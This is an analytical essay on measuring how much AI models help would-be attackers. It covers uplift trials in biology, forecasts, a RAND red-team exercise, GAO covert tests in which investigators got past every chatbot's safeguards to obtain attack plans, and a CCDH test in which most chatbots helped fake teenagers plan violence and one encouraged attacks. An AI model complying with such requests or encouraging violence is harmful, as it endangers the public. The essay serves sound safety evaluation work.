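Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of people would finish the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At those rates, about 75 people per group would give 90% power. But the tasks proved much harder than expected. Only about one person in twenty finished, so a few people could change the result. With five successes in the internet-only group, the model group would have needed 13 for a significant result.

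Using the success rate they observed in the internet-only group, Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. To convert these to success rates, start from the 6.6% who finished without models:

odds without models = 0.066 ÷ 0.934 ≈ 0.071

success rate if the odds double = 0.141 ÷ 1.141 ≈ 12%

success rate if the odds triple = 0.212 ÷ 1.212 ≈ 17%

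If models had raised the success rate from 6.6% to 12%, the trial would have missed the effect almost two times in three. It would have reached the usual target of 80% power only if models had raised the rate to about 20%, roughly three times the rate without them. Detecting a near-doubling with that much power would have taken more than 300 people in each group.

A doubling would matter because twice as many novices could do the work. But the trial is evidence against a very large effect, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points lower with models to 6.9 points higher. "No significant difference" is a fair summary of the result, but the trial can't establish that models don't help novices.

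### Wrong advice or lack of practical skill

Some people took the result as confirmation that tacit knowledge protects against misuse, and others argued that the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. To explain the result, researchers at SecureBio and the policy research organisation RAND went back to the participants' transcripts and notebooks. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the cloning task. Before doing any laboratory work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA and a suitable way to join them. This takes no manual skill, so a model should be able to help.

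In the original analysis, 56 people in the model group requested the correct materials but only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most of the failures happened at the bench. But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct. According to their notebooks, 27 people in the model group used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the right pieces with the wrong method. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench was 41% (12 of 29) rather than 21% (12 of 56).

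Wrong advice from models therefore probably explains part of the disappointing result. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written questions better. We can't assume that 41% of the others would have succeeded with a correct plan, since people who got the plan right may also have been better at laboratory work. Of the 29 people who got the plan right, 17 still failed, so good advice on planning would not have been enough for everyone.

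Participants may also have used the models badly. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a photograph, although a model could have used one to judge whether cells looked healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more did not do significantly better at cell culture. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

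*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), by Jia, Bostock, Mak and four other SecureBio scientists, goes further and argues that inexperience is a weak protection because the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the internet-only group learned cell culture without a teacher, although people traditionally learn it from a mentor. But only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks, even with an equipped laboratory and materials provided. An attacker would have to obtain those and carry out the steps as one continuous project, but could also take longer than eight weeks and ask other people for help.

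### What forecasters expected

During the trial, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict its results: 30 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median predictions for completing all three core tasks.

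| Group | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Virologists' predictions were furthest from the actual success rates. But their predictions imply that models would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' predictions imply that models would double it. The virologists mainly erred by overestimating how well beginners would do with or without help, perhaps because the techniques had become routine for them. The forecasters as a whole expected a gain of 15 percentage points, well outside the trial's confidence interval.

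Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Among the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of people succeeded with models and 5% without, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%, a little more than double the initial 0.3%. They evidently thought that a fivefold gain in laboratory success would increase the overall risk by much less than fivefold, which is reasonable because a laboratory accident or a skilled attacker could also cause such an outbreak.

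The forecasters expected 7% of people with models to succeed in a real repeat in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. These forecasts look cautious given what Rodriguez and colleagues found about the newer models.

### How quickly a trial ages

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published five lessons from the trial, which one of the trial's co-authors wrote as a personal view. The first is that careful trials are too slow for commercial release schedules. A developer usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. This trial took eight weeks in the laboratory, and a team of four spent more than a year on the project. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. Participants got two of them partway through, but GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Active Site released the results in February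 2026, six months after the trial ended, and by December developers' models had advanced several generations.

METR's author therefore proposes running such trials about every six months, alongside the quick automated tests that developers run on each model. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, the developer would strengthen its safeguards. The author acknowledges that this works only if developers can reverse a release decision. They usually can with a model behind an API, but not with an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

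The author sees a shortage of people able to run such trials as a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is between METR's figures for two written tests of biological knowledge: about $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Most of the trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place.

Another lesson is that a trial can underestimate how much a model helps people outside the trial, because they may need months to learn to use it well or to build tools that make it more useful. The last lesson is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, because safeguards also take months to build and test. Both points are sensible, but the first can be taken too far. If people dismiss every result that shows little benefit on the grounds that users will improve,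 no trial could count against the claim that models help.

### Novices or trained biologists

Some critics object that the trial tested novices, although past attackers often had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with science degrees, and US investigators attributed the anthrax letters of 2001 to an army biodefence researcher. Trained people can ask a model precise questions, recognise a wrong answer and put a correct one into practice. They should benefit from a new model earlier than novices, so by the time a trial detects a gain among novices, the model may already have been helping more capable attackers for some time.

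*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps between disciplines. A chemist who needs one virology technique may gain more from a model than a student who has to learn them all or a virologist who already knows them.

The reply is that novices far outnumber experts, and that many experts can already do much of what a model would teach them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 novices for every trained biologist, that the same small share of each group wants to cause harm, and that a model doubles everyone's chance of success. If it raises a novice's chance from 0.01% to 0.02%, it adds 0.1 successes per 1,000 novices who try. If it raises a biologist's from 5% to 10%, it adds 0.05 for the one biologist who tries. Novices then account for two-thirds of the added successes. But if a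 novice's chance without the model is 0.001%, novices add only 0.01 and biologists account for most of the increase. Which group adds more therefore depends on how close to zero a novice's chance is without the model. The trial provides only indirect evidence on that, because it gave participants a working laboratory.

Even among the novices, ability varied widely. If success at cloning and at virus production had been unrelated, between 2% and 3% of each group would have managed both, but 5% to 7% completed the whole core sequence, so success was concentrated in a small number of able people. Those novices are of most concern, and an average over the whole group is weak evidence of how much a model helps them. Hong and colleagues found no sign that the effect of models on cell culture depended on prior biology experience, but nearly all their participants had very little.

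Testing trained people would be harder, as METR's author points out. They are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. They also differ more in skill, so two moderately sized random groups may be poorly matched. Researchers could reduce that problem by having each person work both with and without a model, in random order.

As of early December 2026, no published bench trial with a comparison group has tested 2026 models or trained biologists. In Anthropic's trials, doctoral biologists wrote protocols but did not carry them out. Active Site says it intends to repeat its study and that the method could be extended to people with more training. In November, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 tasks in which AI agents interpret raw laboratory data. The tasks test one skill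 that a good assistant would need, but not whether a person with the assistant does better at the bench.

Automation may also change what a trial should measure. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into molecular biology experiments and operate the instruments. This could reduce the practical skill a user needs. But people built the laboratory, prepared the materials and handled some equipment failures, and the demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. Turner notes that the work doesn't show how much such a system would help a novice. A trial could test this by having some participants send experiments to an automated laboratory while others do the work by hand.

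## Red-team exercises and covert tests

Trials with large random groups take months to organise. A red-team exercise, a test in which people play the attacker to see what a model would give them, needs only a few skilled people and can be over in a day. In some exercises, people also attempt the same task without a model so researchers can compare the results. Many exercises, including two that made the news in 2026, lack this comparison.

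### RAND's attack-planning study

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) described an early exercise that had a comparison group. RAND put experts into about a dozen teams of three and had them play non-state attackers. Each team planned a biological attack for one of four fictional scenarios. According to RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), some teams had only the internet, while others also had a language model. RAND used two models and did not name them.

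Team members could spend up to 80 hours each over seven weeks. RAND varied the teams' skills, and two teams knew about operations but had little background in biology or language models. Nobody could use printed sources or the dark web, so the internet-only teams had somewhat fewer sources than a real attacker without a model would have.

Experts then scored each plan for biological and operational feasibility on a nine-point scale. Scores for plans written with and without a model showed no statistically significant difference. AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, reports that plans written with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average. According to DailyAI, a news site, no team produced a workable plan.

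In October 2023, before it had compared the teams' plans, RAND reported that the models had offered guidance that could help someone plan a biological attack. That was true, but when RAND later compared the plans' scores, it found no sign that teams with this guidance had written better plans than teams without it.

Still, the exercise could have missed a large effect. If four teams had only the internet and eight had a model, the earlier rule of thumb for comparing two averages implies that a difference had to be at least 1.7 standard deviations to have an 80% chance of being detected. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged that the results were sensitive to who was in each team, and one unusually able biologist could easily matter more than access to a chatbot. Matthew Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that neither this study nor OpenAI's trial of GPT-4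 should count as conclusive, given their limitations.

Another criticism is that refusals hid the effect. The models had their safeguards on, so teams spent part of their limited hours on requests that the models refused. The teams got around some refusals, so safeguards may not explain the whole result. But, as with the students in OpenAI's trial, the result applies only to models with safeguards, and versions that didn't refuse might have helped more.

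The models also date from 2023 and were far weaker than those of late 2026. Mouton warned that later models might close the knowledge gap these left. The study is now more useful as an example of method than as evidence about current risk.

### The Government Accountability Office's covert tests

In November 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, published *Artificial Intelligence*, a report on covert tests of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used AI platforms at the time. The tests had no comparison group. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked GAO to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes.

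GAO consulted experts and chose two scenarios: a bombing intended to kill many people and an attack on the electrical grid intended to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, which kept investigators from choosing the pairings. The test had no control group, because every run used a chatbot. The investigators ran the tests in spring 2026 without telling the companies. They tested each platform only once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

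Each of the four platforms produced an attack plan in under 12 hours. Each plan named a method and specific targets in a major city, and three suggested when to attack. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the experts expected the explosives to detonate and the grid attack to have an impact.

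The checks also found errors. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, mentions roads in the wrong place and high walls that would have made it hard to see the targets. GAO still judged the plans viable, but its investigators did not carry them out, so the tests can't show how often a real attacker would have succeeded.

Every platform's safeguards activated at some point, by refusing a request, removing information or suspending the account, and GAO got around them each time. Raw Story's *Chatbots tricked into plotting mass-casualty bombings as guardrails fail* (2026) reports that one platform locked the account only after it had supplied the information.

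One company reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. FedScoop reports that, by the company's count, about a third led to benign answers, a third to refusals and a third to answers less harmful than the investigators had asked for. Those shares leave almost no room for harmful answers, so the company may have classed as benign some of the material that GAO considered dangerous. A refusal rate is also a poor measure of protection, because an attacker who can keep asking may need only a few useful answers out of 300.

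### What the companies told GAO

GAO printed letters from all four companies as appendices to its report. Anthropic accepted that a persistent tester can extract harmful material from a chatbot and said it took the finding seriously, but it could not verify GAO's results and objected to how GAO had compared the models. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid US account, which it considers lower-risk and moderates under different rules.

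Some of these replies limit how far the results apply. Grok might have refused more or less often if GAO had used a different kind of account. All four companies say they have strengthened their safeguards since the tests. Only new tests could show by how much, and better safeguards in November would not have stopped an attacker in the spring.

According to Raw Story, the companies also argued that without a control group, GAO could not show whether a search engine would have given its investigators the same material. This objection matters most for the counterfactual question, and GAO had already conceded part of it. GAO states in its summary that the information "wasn't new" and that the platforms' contribution was to assemble it into viable plans within hours "rather than weeks or months".

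That is a claim about uplift in speed, and it is plausible, because collecting and reconciling scattered information is slow work that language models do well. But GAO timed only the work with the chatbots. The "weeks or months" are an estimate, and may refer to calendar time rather than time spent working. Searching for two hours every evening for a fortnight would take 28 hours, less than two and a half times GAO's upper figure of 12, while two months of full-time work would take more than 300. Both fit "weeks or months", but they imply very different amounts of uplift. GAO also cautioned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

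Hassan told reporters that the threat was "not theoretical" and that it was only a matter of time before someone used AI to plan and carry out a major attack. GAO's results support the view that a chatbot can help with such a plan. They can't show whether that help will make attacks more common.

### CNN's test of ten chatbots

CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit watchdog, published a broader and simpler test on 11 March 2026. According to AFP's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks*, researchers posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland and asked ten chatbots for help with violent attacks, including school shootings and bombings. They asked, for example, about places to target and weapons to use. Their prompts also included clues to a motive, such as racist language or terms from misogynist "incel" forums, to test whether the chatbots would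 take them into account.

Eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the highest rates were 100% for Perplexity and 97% for Meta AI. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. Claude discouraged the user from violence in 76% of its responses and often referred them to crisis helplines. Character.AI encouraged an attack in some cases.

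CCDH called the chatbots a "powerful accelerant for harm", and its chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that they could take someone from a vague impulse to a detailed plan within minutes. The word "accelerant" implies that the chatbots make harm happen faster than it otherwise would. The researchers recorded how often the chatbots helped, but they did not measure how quickly a boy could have found the same information with a search engine.

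Meta said it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem. Google said the researchers had tested an older model that no longer powered Gemini. It added that in its own review, the current model had responded appropriately to the "vast majority" of prompts. Google also said that any practical help the model gave went no further than what people can find "in a library or on the open web".

Google's reply does not contradict CCDH's findings, because it concerns a different model. Nor does it settle how much a chatbot adds. Information can be in a library without a 13-year-old being able to find it, understand it and fit it together with the rest of a plan. On the other hand, some of what the researchers asked for probably was easy to find, since any online map shows where schools are. Google did not publish a comparison with search alongside its reply, so neither side had measured the difference.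 (Whether the public availability of information protects a company in court is a separate question.)

Comparing the information with what is on the web would also miss the effect of encouragement. A chatbot that urges an angry teenager to use a gun might make an attack more likely even if it tells him nothing new, and one that talks him out of it might prevent an attack he could have planned alone. Neither effect would appear in a study of whether people write better plans, because both change how many people attempt an attack.

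### Willingness to help is not uplift

One model can be more willing to help than another, meaning that it complies with a larger share of harmful requests, and still provide less uplift. Suppose one chatbot answers 90 out of 100 dangerous questions, but a quick search would also answer all 90. A second chatbot answers only ten, none of which a search would answer. The first looks much worse in a test like CCDH's, but only the second gives users answers they couldn't get from a search, though the first may save them time.

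Chatbots can easily give wrong advice, and CCDH's percentages count responses that gave help, whether or not it would have worked. GAO checked its plans with experts, so its tests show both that the platforms would help a persistent user and that much of the help was sound. The tests do not show what the same investigators could have done with a search engine.

A test can show that a company's safeguards failed without a comparison group. A company that promises to refuse requests for help with bombings has broken its promise if its chatbot complies, even if the instructions are also in a library book. The GAO director who presented the results said they were evidence that "these products are not fully in the control of the companies" operating them. The tests support this claim because it is about safeguards. Covert testing has an advantage for checking safeguards, because investigators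 see the service as an ordinary customer does and the company can't prepare for them.

A test without a comparison group can give fairly good evidence that uplift is low. If skilled testers spend a long time with a model and get nothing useful, the model probably wouldn't have helped a similar attacker much. But accurate and dangerous answers don't show that uplift is high, because the attacker might have found the same information without the model.

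### Adding a search-only run

GAO could have added the missing comparison by having the same investigators pursue the same goals for the same number of hours with only a search engine, then giving the results to the same experts. One run for each of its two scenarios would have taken at most 24 more hours of testing, plus the time to check the plans.

Each investigator should work on different targets in the two conditions, and half should start with search, because someone who has already obtained a plan from a chatbot knows what to search for. As in the randomised trials, AI summaries in search results should be turned off and the grading should be blind. Because GAO's main claim is about time, those using search should be free to continue past 12 hours until they have a viable plan or give up.

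One run in each condition would still be weak evidence, since investigators differ in skill and luck. If five investigators each worked both ways and all five were faster with a chatbot, the result would be more persuasive. If the chatbot made no difference, each would have an even chance of being faster with it, so all five would be faster only about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). At 12 hours a run, ten runs would take 120 hours, or three working weeks for one person. The search runs might take longer, and the exercise is meant to measure how much longer.

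CCDH would have even less extra work, because its researchers had already written the questions. They could enter each one into a search engine, spend a few minutes reading the results, and have the same people judge whether the answer they found was as useful as the chatbot's. If search gave equally useful answers to nearly all the questions, Google's point about the open web would be largely right. If it did so for only a third, CCDH would have good evidence for calling the chatbots an accelerant.

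These results would apply only to people like the testers. GAO's staff investigate for a living and are probably better at searching than most would-be attackers, so a comparison using them might understate what a chatbot adds for a novice. A search-only run also wouldn't show what an attacker could have got from a different chatbot. But it would replace GAO's guess of "weeks or months" with a measurement. The companies that objected to the lack of a control group could run the comparison themselves, since GAO shared its findings with them on request.

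## From an average effect to the cause of one incident

A trial estimates what would happen if more people like its participants got a model. Investigators of an attack want to know whether this attacker, who had the model and succeeded, would have failed without it. Statisticians call the first a question about "the effects of causes" and the second a question about "the causes of effects". Dawid and Musio (2021), in *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, argue that the two kinds of question need different methods, and that even perfect data on the effects of causes may not answer a question about the cause of an effect.

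Dawid, Musio and Fienberg (2013), in *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality*, explain the difference with an imaginary trial of aspirin. Of the people who take it, 30% lose their headache within half an hour, compared with 12% of those who don't. If Ann has a headache and resembles the participants, these figures are all she needs to decide whether to take an aspirin. But if she has already taken one and her headache has gone, whether the aspirin cured it depends on what would have happened without the aspirin, which nobody can observe.

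Courts also separate the two questions. In 2014, more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes (general causation) and that it had caused theirs (specific causation). The court found no adequate evidence of general causation at the lower doses. It left general causation open at the highest dose, but found that the two women whose cases it examined closely could not establish specific causation. A trial of a language model is evidence of general causation.

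### The probability of necessity

The probability of necessity measures specific causation. It is the chance that a harm that occurred with the model's help would not have occurred without it. Dawid and his co-authors call it the probability of causation. *Probabilities of Causation* (Tian and Pearl 2013, dating from 2000) shows how to bound it with data.

Let p₁ be the success rate with the model in a randomised trial and p₀ the success rate without it. Some people would succeed either way, and some would fail either way. Others would succeed only with the model. There may also be people who would succeed only without it, because the model would lead them astray. The trial measures two sums:

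p₁ = share who succeed either way + share who succeed only with the model

p₀ = share who succeed either way + share who succeed only without the model

An attacker who succeeded with the model either needed it or would have succeeded anyway. If the attacker is like a randomly chosen participant, then

probability of necessity = share who succeed only with the model ÷ p₁

The trial can't measure that share directly, because nobody makes the same attempt both with and without the model. But the share must be at least p₁ − p₀, or the model group could not have done as well as it did. It also can't exceed p₁, since everyone in it succeeds with the model, or 1 − p₀, since everyone in it fails without the model. Dividing by p₁ gives the bounds:

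max(0, 1 − p₀/p₁) ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(1, (1 − p₀)/p₁)

When the risk ratio is above 1, the lower bound is 1 − 1/(risk ratio). For Ann it is 1 − 12/30, or 0.6, and the upper bound is 1, so there is at least a 60% chance that the aspirin cured her headache. A larger trial would measure the 30% and the 12% more precisely, but the gap between 0.6 and 1 would remain.

To narrow the gap, *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) also uses partial knowledge of how the variables affect one another, which rules out some possibilities. For instance, if a model helps only by improving the attacker's plan, data on how often people produce good plans and how often good plans succeed can reduce the upper bound. Dawid and Musio report that such data don't change the lower bound if nobody knows how good this attacker's plan was.

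### When the lower bound is the exact value

If the model never makes anyone do worse, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, then nobody succeeds only without the model. The share who succeed only with it is therefore p₁ − p₀, so the probability of necessity is exactly 1 − p₀/p₁.

This assumption is reasonable for many poisons, which rarely protect anyone from the disease they cause, but it is harder to defend for a source of advice. Hong and colleagues often found wrong advice in the Active Site trial, and such advice could make someone fail who would otherwise have followed a correct published protocol.

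Misleading answers make the probability of necessity higher than 1 − p₀/p₁. If a model ruined some attempts and the group using it still succeeded more often than the group without it, the model must have turned more failures into successes than the difference in averages suggests. So a developer can't use its model's mistakes to argue that a successful attacker probably didn't need the model, unless the mistakes also lowered the success rate.

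*Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers another way to get an exact value, which is to assume that the outcomes with and without the treatment are independent among people with the same recorded characteristics. With no characteristics recorded, the probability of necessity is then 1 − p₀. According to the paper, both this assumption and monotonicity may fail in practice. Independence is particularly doubtful here, because able people tend to do well with or without a model. If they do, 1 − p₀ is still an upper limit, and often a much tighter one than the general formula gives.

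### What the trials imply

The table applies these formulas to three trial results. The last column assumes that people who succeed with a model are at least as likely as the average participant to succeed without one.

| Outcome | With models (p₁) | Internet only (p₀) | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity | The same, if able people tend to do well either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written and computer tasks in biology | 17% | 5% | 3.4 | 0.71 to 1 | 0.71 to 0.95 |
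| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 | 0.20 to 0.65 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.93 |

The figures in the top row come from Zhang and colleagues. Of every 17 correct answers that novices gave with models, at least 12 would have been wrong without the models. Mistakenly using the published odds ratio of 4.16 in the formula would raise the lower bound from 0.71 to 0.76. The odds ratio's confidence interval is wide enough that, with the internet-only rate held at 5%, the lower bound could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.81.

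These are mostly rates per answer, not per attack, so we can't simply apply the lower bound of 0.71 to a whole attack. If an attack needed two correct answers and the chances of getting them were independent, the risk ratio would be 3.4², or about 11.6, and the lower bound would rise to 0.91. The chances probably aren't independent, since someone who can find one answer is more likely to find the next.

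In the cell culture figures, 69 of every 100 people succeeded with a model, and 55 of every 100 succeeded without one. If the models caused nobody to fail, 14 of the 69 succeeded because of them, which gives the lower bound of 0.20. For the upper bound of 0.65 to be right, models would have to enable all 45 people who would have failed alone to succeed, and also cause 31 of the 55 who would have succeeded alone to fail, which is hard to believe. The last column is more realistic, and it puts the probability below one half, so most of the people who succeeded with a model probably didn't need it. Sampling error adds uncertainty, because the confidence interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.97 to 1.62, which would put the lower bound anywhere from 0 to 0.38.

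We can learn almost nothing about an individual from the bottom row. Assuming monotonicity would give a probability of −0.27, which is impossible. Either the models misled some people or the model group was unlucky, and with only four successes against five, bad luck is enough to explain the result. The confidence interval for this risk ratio extends up to 2.62, which would give a lower bound of 0.62. So the result is no evidence that a particular attacker would have succeeded without a model.

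### The doubling-of-risk rule

Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely true than not. Since 1 − 1/(risk ratio) is above one half whenever the risk ratio is above 2, many US courts have used a doubling of risk as a test of specific causation in lawsuits over drugs and toxic substances. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (1994), a guide for judges, put the threshold at "a relative risk greater than 2.0" (relative risk is another name for the risk ratio). Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list on a defence lawyer's blog, includes several decisions that require a ratio above 2. Zhang and colleagues' result would meet this test, but the cell culture result would not.

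If the risk ratio is above 2 and the person is like the people studied, the probability of necessity must be above one half, so Tian and Pearl call the rule a conservative reading of "more probable than not". But a ratio below 2 doesn't show that the probability is below one half, because the formula gives only a lower bound. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean Supreme Court decision about smoking and lung cancer, makes this point and adds that courts must weigh the calculation alongside the other evidence.

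A court that rejects a claim solely because the risk ratio is 1.8 therefore treats the minimum probability that the product caused the harm as the best estimate. A defendant can argue that the two are equal, but would have to show that the product never prevents the harm for anyone and that the claimant is typical of the people studied. For a language model, the first condition means that the model never misleads an attacker who would otherwise have succeeded.

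### Attackers are not trial participants

Dawid and colleagues apply a trial's success rates to one person only if the trial's groups are comparable with each other and the person is comparable with the participants. The person's decision to use the treatment must also give no further information about how they would have done with or without it. The researchers say that real examples meeting these conditions are hard to find.

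Skill alone can make a large difference. Suppose half the participants in a trial are novices, half have training, and the model misleads nobody. The figures are invented.

| Participants | Success without the model | Success with the model | Risk ratio | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0% | 20% | undefined | 1 |
| Trained people | 40% | 50% | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| Everyone | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 0.43 |

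The overall figure of 0.43 is wrong for both groups, because a novice who succeeded certainly needed the model and a trained person probably didn't. A court that applied the doubling rule to the overall ratio of 1.75 would reject a claim about a novice's attack that could not have succeeded without the model. An investigator who knows the attacker's background should use results for people with a similar background, if the trial included enough of them.

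Attackers also choose whether to use a model, while a trial assigns people at random. A fraudster who turns to a model after months of failure has already shown that he is unlikely to succeed alone. A skilled programmer who uses one to save typing might have an excellent chance of succeeding without it. Tian and Pearl prove that when people choose for themselves, a trial's success rates alone place no limits on the probability of necessity.

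They illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over a drug. In a randomised trial, 16 in every 1,000 people die with the drug and 14 without it, so the usual calculation puts the probability of necessity at 1 − 14/16, or 0.125. Outside the trial, half of all patients choose the drug. Among 1,000 patients who take it, two die, and among 1,000 who avoid it, 28 die. At the trial's rate of 14 per 1,000, 28 of these 2,000 patients would die if none took the drug. The patients who avoided it account for all 28 of those deaths, so the two who took it and died would both have lived without it. The probability of necessity is therefore 1, not 0.125.

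Tian and Pearl chose these numbers to make the point, but something similar could happen with AI misuse. A trial would understate how often the model was needed if skilled criminals kept to their own tools and the model's users were mostly people who couldn't succeed alone, and would overstate it if skilled attackers were the keenest users. To do the same calculation for attackers, we would need a trial on the same kind of people, and we would need to know how often real attempts succeed with and without models. Those rates are hard to get because many failed attempts go unnoticed.

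Sometimes it isn't certain that the attacker used a model. When exposure is uncertain in this way, Dawid and colleagues multiply the probability of necessity by the probability that the exposure took place. If the probability of necessity is at least 0.71 and there is a 60% chance that the attacker used a model, the probability that the model caused the incident is at least 0.42.

### Incidents that come to light because they succeeded

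The probability of necessity is about harms that occurred, so there is nothing wrong with starting from a successful attack. The problem comes when people try to estimate the risk ratio from a collection of such attacks. Suppose investigators find that 70 of 100 successful break-ins involved a model. To know whether models raised the success rate, they also need to know how many attempts failed. Here are two possibilities, each with 1,000 attempts in total:

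| Attempts with a model | Attempts without a model | Success rate with | Success rate without | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 14% | 6% | 2.3 |
| 900 | 100 | 7.8% | 30% | 0.26 |

The same 100 break-ins could mean that attackers with models succeed more than twice as often as attackers without them, or only about a quarter as often. As more attackers adopt models, models will appear in more successful attacks even if they make no difference. A ratio calculated this way still wouldn't measure a causal effect unless attackers with and without models were otherwise alike.

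Medical researchers have a partial solution, the case-control study, which compares people who have a disease with people who don't. Dawid and colleagues discuss a French study of the diabetes drug benfluorex, which compared 27 patients with unexplained heart-valve disease and 54 without it. Nineteen of the 27 had taken the drug, but only three of the 54 had. Because the researchers chose how many patients of each kind to include, we can't tell from the study how common the disease was among users, so we can't calculate a risk ratio. We can calculate an odds ratio, which is close to the risk ratio if the disease is rare. Here it was about 40, or 17 after adjustment for other differences between the patients.

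An equivalent study of AI misuse would compare successful attacks with a sample of failed ones. Samples from a provider's own logs would omit the most important comparison group, attackers who used no model.

Successful attackers are also more skilled, on average, than the whole group of people who tried. In the invented trial of novices and trained people, trained people were half of the participants but 71% of those who succeeded with the model. If we know only that an attack succeeded, we should raise our estimates of the attacker's skill and of the chance that they could have succeeded without a model.

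### More than one sufficient cause

Suppose an intruder asks two models for the same piece of code and both supply a version that works. If either model had been unavailable, the intruder would have used the other's code. The probability of necessity is therefore zero for each model, although the attack might have been impossible without any model. Lawyers and philosophers call this overdetermination. Zhang and colleagues let participants use several models at once, so the lower bound of 0.71 applies to access to models in general. The bound for any single model could be much lower.

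It would be strange to conclude that neither model contributed to the attack. Höfler (2005), in *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, describes an alternative by the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman, who treats a cause as one part of a set of factors that together are enough to produce the outcome. Both models would then count as causes, because each belongs to such a set. Höfler considers this approach more useful for clarifying concepts than for estimating anything from data. Dawid and Musio think the general theory of competing causes is not yet mature. Tian and Pearl concede that the probability of necessity is too crude for harms that develop in several stages.

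If an attack required both a stolen password and a program written by a model, the probability of necessity is 1 for each. These probabilities can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of responsibility, and a probability of 0.71 doesn't mean that the model caused 71% of the damage.

The baseline matters here too. Click rates in the phishing experiment were 54% for AI-written emails and 12% for generic ones, so there is at least a 78% chance that someone who clicked on an AI-written email would not have clicked on a generic one. Emails by human experts did as well as the AI-written ones, so if the alternative was an expert's email, the lower bound is zero.

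Statistics can't settle which comparison is right. Dawid and colleagues give the example of US states suing tobacco companies to recover health costs. Smokers tend to die younger, so the companies could argue that smoking had reduced those costs. Courts usually refused to hear that defence and compared the actual costs with those in an imagined world where people lived just as long but were healthier. Courts hearing AI cases may similarly have to decide whether a developer can argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a rival's model.

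### Harm that came sooner or was larger

The formula depends only on whether harm happens, but a model can also make harm happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives an example with two pairs of twins. A is exposed to a hazard and dies during the study. A's unexposed twin also dies during the study, but later. B is exposed, B's twin is not, and both survive. The hazard brought A's death forward, but one of the two people in each group died, so the risk ratio is 1 and the lower bound is zero.

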